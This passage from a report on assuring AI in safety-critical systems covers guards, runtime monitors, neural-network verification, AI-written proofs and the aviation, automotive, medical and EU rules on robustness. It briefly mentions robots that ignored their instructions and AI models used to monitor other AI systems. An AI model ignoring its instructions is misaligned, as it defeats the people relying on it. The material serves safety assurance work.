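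Guards with simpler sensors avoid this dependence but protect against fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A US study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and braking can't prevent all of them. Guards can also be overloaded, as Waymo's remote workers were during the San Francisco power cut.

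Engineers can sometimes change the task so that safety doesn't depend on AI. A driverless shuttle bus that shares the road with pedestrians needs AI to recognise them, but if it runs on its own fenced track, a conventional system may be enough to keep it safe.

### Tasks without a simple check

A guard needs a definition of a wrong answer that a program can apply, and many tasks for language models have none. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in their October 2025 paper that correctness is hard to specify or check in programming, research, correspondence and dealing with customers, yet failures in these tasks can have serious consequences. Suppose a model summarises a patient's notes for a surgeon. A simple program can confirm that every drug in the summary also appears in the notes, but it can't detect that the model left out a remark that should have delayed the operation.

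The check might then have to be another AI model, which Bloomfield and Rushby say should differ from the system it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating that reliability brings back the original problem of assuring an AI component. Human reviewers could do the checking instead, but people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely.

Bloomfield and Rushby also mention running several copies of a model on slightly different inputs, for example to detect bias. The hospital could extend this by wording each summary request four ways and sending any summaries that disagree to a doctor. This uses the model's sensitivity to small changes as a warning, but it misses errors that the copies share. For example, it would not have caught the robots that ignored their instructions, because they would all have behaved the same way.

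Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should stop trying to align AI models as a way to make AI safe. Their argument is strong for an aircraft that must stay inside a boundary. It is weaker for the surgeon's summary, where any automatic check of the content would depend on some model's reliability, so work on the models themselves remains necessary. Engineers can still limit the damage from outside the model. They could let the agent draft an order but not send it, or let it make only reversible changes.

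### Proving that a network tolerates small changes

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program or network has a stated property. For an image classifier, this property is usually *local robustness*:

for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, the network gives the same answer for x′ as for x

Here x is one image, xᵢ is the brightness of its i-th pixel, and ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel. Tests can't establish this because there are too many images to try. Even if each of 1,000 pixels could only be slightly darker, unchanged or slightly brighter, there would be 3¹⁰⁰⁰ images.

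Verification tools work with ranges instead of single images. Suppose a tiny network receives the brightness of two pixels, a and b, and brakes if its score is positive:

h = a − b, or 0 if that is negative

k = a + b − 0.85, or 0 if that is negative

score = 2h − k

For a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the car brakes. To prove that it still brakes when each pixel changes by up to 0.1, the tool considers all values of a from 0.5 to 0.7 and of b from 0.2 to 0.4. Then h is at least 0.1 and k is at most 0.25, so the score is at least 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the car always brakes. The bound is lower than necessary because it combines the lowest h, which needs a = 0.5, with the highest k, which needs a = 0.7.

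The tool therefore splits the range of a in half and calculates again:

| Range of a | Lowest h | Highest k | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Both bounds are positive, so the car brakes for every permitted image. In a large network, many units like h and k may switch between zero and a positive value, and in the worst case each one doubles the number of pieces to check.

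Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a yearly contest between such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines more refined bounds with the same kind of splitting. One of the contest's benchmarks uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model by current standards, has about 65 times as many. Including a network in the contest doesn't mean that the tools can prove much about it. The difficulty of a proof depends on the permitted change as well as the network's size, and the time limits for all the questions in one benchmark add up to at most six hours.

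Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. In June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that methods for guaranteeing robustness did not scale to the object detector of a self-driving car. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues report severe difficulties with applying formal verification directly to large general-purpose models.

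Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds every result. For an input very close to the boundary between two answers, the order in which the computer adds numbers can decide which answer it gives.

### Changes outside the proven distance

A robustness proof covers only small changes to one image. A typical problem in the contest specifies one image, one value of ε and one time limit. A developer can repeat the proof for 10,000 street scenes, but must still show that those scenes represent the streets where the car will drive.

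Even a slight shift of the camera can change an image by more than the proof covers. Suppose the proof lets each pixel change by at most ε = 0.01, and a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a white wall. If the camera turns by the width of one pixel, pixels at the edge of the coat may jump from 0.1 to 0.9, which is 80 times the permitted change. Raising ε to 0.8 wouldn't help, because the permitted images would then include many without a pedestrian, and no sensible detector should give the same answer for all of them. A proof could cover changes in the camera's angle instead of changes in pixels, but it would then depend on a model of how the scene looks from each angle.

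A proof that extra words don't affect the output establishes the wrong property when those words change the requirement. If the pharmacy has to keep one box in reserve, the correct answer changes, so the proof would mean that the system gets the new question wrong.

The miscalibrated robot arm's first camera image was identical to the normal one. A robustness proof would therefore apply and guarantee the same movement, but the miscalibration would make that movement miss the bowl.

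### AI that writes software and proves it correct

A pedestrian detector runs in the car, so its fragility matters whenever the car is driven. If an AI model instead writes the program that controls the brakes, the model is used only before the car is sold. The car runs a conventional program, which engineers can analyse without knowing how the model works.

The model can also write a proof that the program is correct. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up along the way, because a small program called a *proof checker* rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Rewording the model's instructions might stop it from finding a proof, but it can't make a sound checker accept an invalid one.

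*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied this method to 123 widely used open-source libraries in October 2026. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs large numbers of generated inputs. The proofs cover 239 of the project's test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each test program exits normally on every input below 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

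OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software automatically converted the existing tests into specifications and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. The proof covers all inputs, unlike a test, which tries one at a time.

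The result therefore doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. If users start sending a library much stranger files, its failure rate under the proven conditions stays at zero, whereas a detector's overall failure rate rises as fog becomes more common. But the guarantee applies only to the compiled code that Claude analysed, running in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A company that uses another processor, larger files or functions that the test programs never call needs further evidence. The proofs also show only that the programs don't crash, so a library that calculated the wrong dose of a drug every time could still satisfy them.

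Google DeepMind proved more demanding properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, including secrecy and authentication. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total, because the checker does not verify them.

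### Proofs of the wrong thing

Fragility can return if an AI model also writes the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate a deliberately false statement, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", into formal language. The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement no longer applied to anything, and a checker would accept a proof of it.

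Researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of Etcd's method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program. Because the checker can't detect this mismatch, people need to review the specification. A mechanical translation of the code is also safer than a model's summary of it.

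Errors can also occur in the layers beneath the verified part. The formally verified cryptographic library libcrux produced wrong outputs because of a bug in a lower layer, according to Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the company behind the library. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, recommends that developers state what they verified, against which specification and on what assumptions. Ariane 5 shows why a safety case needs this information. A proof that the guidance software never fails at Ariane 4's speeds could have been valid, but anyone who read its assumption about speed would have seen that it didn't cover the new rocket.

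Such proofs can also strengthen guards. The guard that keeps an aircraft inside its airspace is a short program with a clear specification, so an AI model could write it and prove it correct even if nobody can verify the AI system that flies the aircraft.

### Monitoring the system in service

Zheng and colleagues recommend that AI components in systems approved only for tested conditions output "unknown" when their inputs violate the assumptions behind that approval. A monitor can then switch to a simpler, verified controller that brings the vehicle to a safe state.

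The monitor's sensitivity is hard to set. If it checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000, it will interrupt the journey about every 17 minutes. Lowering the sensitivity reduces interruptions but lets more unfamiliar scenes go unnoticed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing driving conditions into narrower categories and giving each its own guard, such as radar with emergency braking for heavy traffic, and cameras that look further ahead with speed reduction for motorways. The detector that chooses between the guards also needs assurance, though its task is simpler than driving.

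Monitoring can also reveal problems before anyone is hurt. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a car might have to stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the safety case probably contains a mistake.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use such indicators to update confidence in a safety case during operation. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, which found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests before use, or 95.66%. They divide the evidence for the claim that the detector performs well into three parts that add up to 1:

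belief = 2,334 ÷ 2,442 = 0.9558

disbelief = 106 ÷ 2,442 = 0.0434

uncertainty = 2 ÷ 2,442 = 0.0008

The extra 2 in the denominator leaves some uncertainty even after many tests. Herd and Heinemann then increase the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data. During operation, a monitor counts a violation whenever the detector misses too large a share of the nearby cones in an image. Confidence in the claim rises during periods without violations, and a violation immediately shifts weight from belief to disbelief.

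An ordinary statistical update would react much more slowly. If the detector missed ten cones in a row, adding them to the 2,440 earlier results would lower its estimated success rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%. The immediate penalty is more useful as an alarm, but the resulting number is not a probability in the usual sense, so an authority can't compare it with a target such as one failure in 10,000.

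Herd and Heinemann tested the method in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. A real car would need another way to identify missed cones, perhaps a different sensor or a later review of the recordings. The method also assumes that successive periods are independent, which is doubtful if the car is driving through the same fog in all of them.

### The place of perturbation tests

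Aircraft makers test what happens when birds hit a propeller because bird strikes are a known hazard. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that such tests are one step among many. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. Perturbation tests can play a similar part for AI if developers specify in the safety case which hazard each change represents.

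*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects evidence about a model to hazards in the system around it. In one example, a model recommends treatment for sepsis, and a known hazard is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. This hazard suggests two tests. Engineers could change a patient's blood pressure from low to high, leave the rest of the record alone, and check that the recommendation changes. They could also reorder the entries in the record and check that the recommendation stays the same. The reordering test isn't enough on its own, because a model that ignored blood pressure would pass it.

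The size of each change should come from measurements in service. Turning a robot's camera by 25 degrees is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but a safety case needs evidence of whether a turn of 2 degrees or 10 is realistic.

Engineers also need to set a limit on the drop before they run the tests. Suppose a car's guard allows the detector to miss 1% of pedestrians overall. The detector misses 0.4% with a correctly aligned camera, and 5% of journeys take place with a camera that someone has knocked. If q is the share missed on those journeys, then

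0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × q ≤ 1%

so q can be at most 12.4%, which allows a drop of 12 points. An average limit like this may still be unacceptable, because the affected car would miss one pedestrian in eight until somebody repaired it. A stricter limit for each condition would prevent that. To support a limit of 2% at 95% confidence, the detector would have to find all of 150 independently chosen pedestrians with the camera knocked.

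Some of the tests should use kinds of change that the developer hasn't seen. Robots trained on altered camera views still had other weaknesses, which might have been missed if the developer had also chosen the test conditions. Once a developer has trained on a withheld set of variants, the assessor needs a new set.

Every update to the model, harness or equipment requires another round of tests, with results reported for each case as well as the average. The record should also include versions that didn't pass. If a developer submits 14 versions that are all slightly worse than the limit allows, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will pass.

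## What do standards and regulators require?

Regulators mostly let developers decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable. The main texts on AI in aircraft, cars and medical devices call for evidence that a system works under varied conditions, but none sets a general limit on how far its score may fall. These texts differ in legal force. A law binds everyone it covers, guidance explains what an authority expects, and a standard is voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract requires it.

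### Aviation: which systems the rules leave out

The most detailed text is a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which serves as guidance until binding rules exist. EASA proposed the first of those rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and at a conference in September 2026 it still described them as a proposal (EASA, 2026). It also released a new issue of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments closing on 12 August.

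Two organisations that write aviation standards, SAE International and EUROCAE, are preparing a joint standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They had planned to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

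The FAA certifies aircraft, and NASA researchers advise it. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence that an authority would need.

| Text | Learning systems covered |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data and stay fixed after approval |
| EASA concept paper, 2026 proposal | Also reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
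| ARP6983/ED-324, 2025 draft | Models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed |
| NASA recommendations, 2024 | The same, but only networks in which information flows one way from input to output |

The 2024 paper and the draft standard don't cover most leading language models, because their developers use reinforcement learning. The rules proposed in 2025 also leave generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EUROCAE doesn't plan to study what its standard would need for reinforcement learning until mid-2027.

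The texts also limit how dangerous the failure of an AI system may be. Assurance levels for aircraft software run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B and C to D, for functions whose failure would have minor effects. In its 2024 paper, EASA initially accepts models trained on labelled data only at level C or below, and other models only at D. The draft joint standard also allows nothing above level C for aircraft. EASA's proposed rules exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*.

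These limits work only if the hazard rating is right. Boeing rated unintended movements by MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, as "Major", which normally corresponds to level C. A rule allowing AI components up to level C would have allowed one with the same mistaken rating.

Makers can already apply for approval case by case, because an authority can add requirements, called special conditions, to a single project. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* contains one that the European agency wrote in 2022 for small aeroplanes.

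AI tools used to develop aircraft may face fewer requirements than AI that runs on board. EASA suggests that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This would favour an AI model that writes conventional software together with a proof that a separate program can check.

### The robustness evidence EASA asks for

Under the 2024 paper, a manufacturer seeking approval for a network that finds the runway in camera images would have to study changes at several stages.

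| What the maker varies | In the runway example |
|---|---|
| Training | Replace or mislabel some photographs, or start from other random values |
| Ordinary inputs | Add sensor noise throughout the approved conditions |
| Adverse inputs | Test snow, fog, scenes outside the approved conditions and deliberately misleading images |

The maker must repeat the input tests on the version that runs in the aircraft, because converting a model for another computer can change its behaviour. EASA also expects mathematical proofs to help with robustness, but says current methods seem limited to local evaluations.

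Noise and fog don't change the runway's position, so a network that always reported the same position could pass some of these tests. The agency therefore also requires tests against the component's stated requirements. A robot, for example, could be required to fetch a different object when the instruction names a different one. Testing this would have exposed the robots that ignored their instructions.

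Performance tests must also cover every pair of operating parameters, such as brightness and distance. Suppose the maker uses ten parameters and divides each into five ranges. That gives 45 pairs of parameters, each with 25 combinations of ranges, or 1,125 combinations. Each test scene covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen kinds of scene could cover them all. Testing every combination of all ten parameters would take 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, kinds of scene. Testing pairs can reveal interactions like those found in robots when the camera moved and the image was noisy, but it can miss a failure that occurs only with dusk, a wet runway and a dirty lens together.

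None of these objectives sets a maximum drop. Agogino and colleagues also leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger. In their slides, SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", but they don't give the thresholds. This view is narrow because a model that meets its threshold can still be unsafe if its requirements are wrong.

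### Describing the operating conditions

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system may operate. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where the ODD can include weather, places, times of day and types of road. For example, a company might allow its cars to drive themselves only on motorways, by day and in dry weather.

For aircraft, EASA asks for one description of the whole system's operating conditions and another that translates these into the more detailed conditions that matter to the AI component. The first might specify "daylight, with at least five kilometres of visibility", and the second might give ranges for image brightness and the apparent size of the runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that the boundaries of the two don't always match. Low sun on a wet runway could overexpose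 an image even when the weather meets the first description.

The same paper raises a more basic problem. The authority asks for a full specification of the conditions, but engineers often choose machine learning because they can't write one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which proposes its own method, says developers also get little help with this task.

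The European agency wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that one way to look for gaps is to divide the ODD into cells and check the data in each. In the runway example, even a million photographs would leave at least 89% of the 9.8 million cells empty. Some of those cells may combine conditions that cannot occur together, such as bright sunlight and midnight, and the agency lets makers describe such dependencies. For cars, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can list every situation and that tests should instead cover all essential scenarios.

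A written limit also has no effect unless the system enforces it. Pai argues that the design around an aircraft's model must ensure that the model receives only inputs from its approved domain. This is difficult because, as the National Academies point out, a detector for fog or darkness may itself rely on machine learning and make mistakes.

Suppose the maker of the pedestrian detector that failed on 1 in 100 demands in fog excludes fog from the operational design domain, and the car recognises fog 90% of the time. On a coast where fog makes up 20% of demands, the detector would still face 2% of all demands in fog that the car had not recognised. Those demands would add 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the probability of failure, two and a half times the contribution from clear weather.

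*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds that most audits of general-purpose AI assess a system's general properties without considering where it will operate, and proposes ODDs for other kinds of AI too. For the pharmacy's agent, the ODD could list the permitted requests, languages and spreadsheet layouts. Testers would then know which variants to write, but they would still have trouble deciding whether the list covers a new request.

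### What aircraft makers must repeat after a change

The 2024 paper specifies which evidence a maker can reuse when it changes an approved AI component. The table simplifies the agency's much longer list.

| Change | Collect new data? | Retest the trained model? | Retest the installed version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New place of use, such as another airport | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
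| Newer software for training the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| New computer on board | No | No | Yes |

A new airport therefore requires new evidence even if the model is unchanged. The maker can keep some of its earlier work, including its choice of model design.

A company that buys a trained model needs more than the seller's test scores. It must check that the model's stated operating conditions suit the new use, assemble its own test data, and test the model's stability and robustness in the intended system. EASA also wants buyers to deactivate functions they don't need. That could be very hard with a general language model, whose abilities are not stored in separate parts that an engineer can switch off.

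### Road vehicles

Car makers have to combine several standards. One of them, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing is broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera. Engineers classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They reduce known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use, and look for unknown ones with varied simulations and long road trials.

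ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components. Under it, engineers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its data, including robustness, and describe the range of inputs the model must handle. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional standard that ISO can publish faster than a full one.

UL 4600 covers the safety case for a self-driving product as a whole. Its users must support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning, as the National Academies note, and that includes claims about the operational design domain (ODD). UL 4600 sets no pass mark for road tests. ISO 21448 requires engineers to set acceptance criteria and validation targets, but they choose the values.

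All three standards also apply after a vehicle is released. Under ISO 21448, makers watch for previously unknown hazards in the field, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds measures for AI components in operation. Under UL 4600, makers track safety performance indicators and revise the safety case when the vehicle or its surroundings change. In the United States these standards are voluntary, and makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal rules, without prior government approval.

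### Medical devices: agreeing on updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain future updates when it approves a device. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the intended changes, explains how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their benefits and risks. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

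Suppose a program flags possible bleeding in adults' brain scans. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the program on scans from new scanner models, provided that the 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds detected lies entirely above 90% and false alarms do not increase.

The retrained program finds 376 of the 400 bleeds (94%) in a new set of representative scans, with no change in false alarms. The standard error is the square root of 0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 400, or about 1.2 percentage points, so the confidence interval starts at about 91.6%. The maker can release this version without another application if it follows the rest of the plan. If it had tested only 100 bleeds and found 94, the interval would have started at about 89%, and the maker could not have released the version under the plan.

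The maker now wants to offer the program for children. The plan covers only adults, so it doesn't permit this update, even if the program detects 99% of children's bleeds. Adding a new group of patients changes the device's intended use, so the maker has to apply to the FDA again.

The operating conditions for a medical device thus include its patients and users as well as its equipment. The National Academies note that error rates can rise when a veterans' hospital uses an imaging system trained at a university hospital. A plan like the one above would reveal this only if its test scans came from enough patients like those at the new hospital. The FDA reviews the proposed tests and limits for each device but sets no general figure for an acceptable drop in performance.

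### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include AI for listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Providers must make their systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and protect them against attacks such as deliberately misleading inputs.

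In the instructions for use, providers must state their system's intended purpose, its accuracy, how they measured that accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance. Under Article 9, they must also test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. The law doesn't set the thresholds. Under Article 15, the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, so lawmakers clearly expected benchmarks to play some part.

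A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that its system complies. But if a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change control plans.

Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms that engineers can test. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards. Without a listed standard, a provider has to justify its own choice of tests.

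The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, partly because the standards were late. Providers should therefore check the current consolidated law for their deadline.

Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars. Instead, the Act changes the laws for those sectors so that future rules take its requirements into account. EASA presents its proposed specifications as a response to the chapter that contains Article 15.

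### Which texts would accept a benchmark score?

A benchmark score can be part of the evidence in every field, but its weight depends on how well the benchmark matches the intended use.

| Field | Is a public benchmark score enough? | Tests under varied conditions | Acceptable drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation guidance and drafts | No | Noise, adverse conditions and, for the European agency, pairs of parameters | No fixed figure |
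| Road vehicle standards | No | Known hazards and a search for unknown ones | The maker sets acceptance criteria |
| FDA change control plans | No, unless the agreed plan relies on it | Data that represent the intended patients and equipment | The maker proposes limits and the FDA reviews them |
| EU AI Act | Not ruled out, if the test suits the purpose | Resilience to errors and faults, with the methods left to standards | Undefined |

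The AI Act gives providers the most room to rely mainly on a benchmark. But a score on unchanged problems would show little about how a system handles errors and inconsistencies in its inputs, so the provider would need further evidence of robustness.

### Should regulators set a fixed limit?

A fixed limit, such as "no more than two points lost when the input contains typing errors", would make products easier to compare and give small companies a clear target. It would also stop developers from choosing a generous limit after seeing their results. Authorities with few AI specialists could check it easily. Aviation already uses numerical targets for how often dangerous failures may occur.

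A drop in score is a poor quantity for a rule to limit, though, because its meaning depends on the original score. A two-point drop gives a detector that succeeds 99.9% of the time 21 times as many failures, but gives a system that succeeds 60% of the time only 5% more. A rule based on the drop alone would treat the two alike. It would also favour a system that did equally badly on the original and changed problems, because its score would not drop.

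The drop also depends on who writes the variants. A developer could meet the limit by choosing mild changes. If the authority also specified the changes, developers could train for those alone, as with the robots trained on altered camera views. An authority could reduce this problem by keeping some variants secret and replacing them regularly, but it would have to write and check new ones for each kind of product.

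Regulators could instead set a tolerable rate of harm and have each developer use it to calculate the acceptable drop in performance before testing, as in the earlier example of the car with a knocked camera. The FDA's plans and Article 9 of the AI Act already require developers to commit to limits in advance. The developer would still propose both the changes and the limit, so the regulator would need enough expertise to challenge them.
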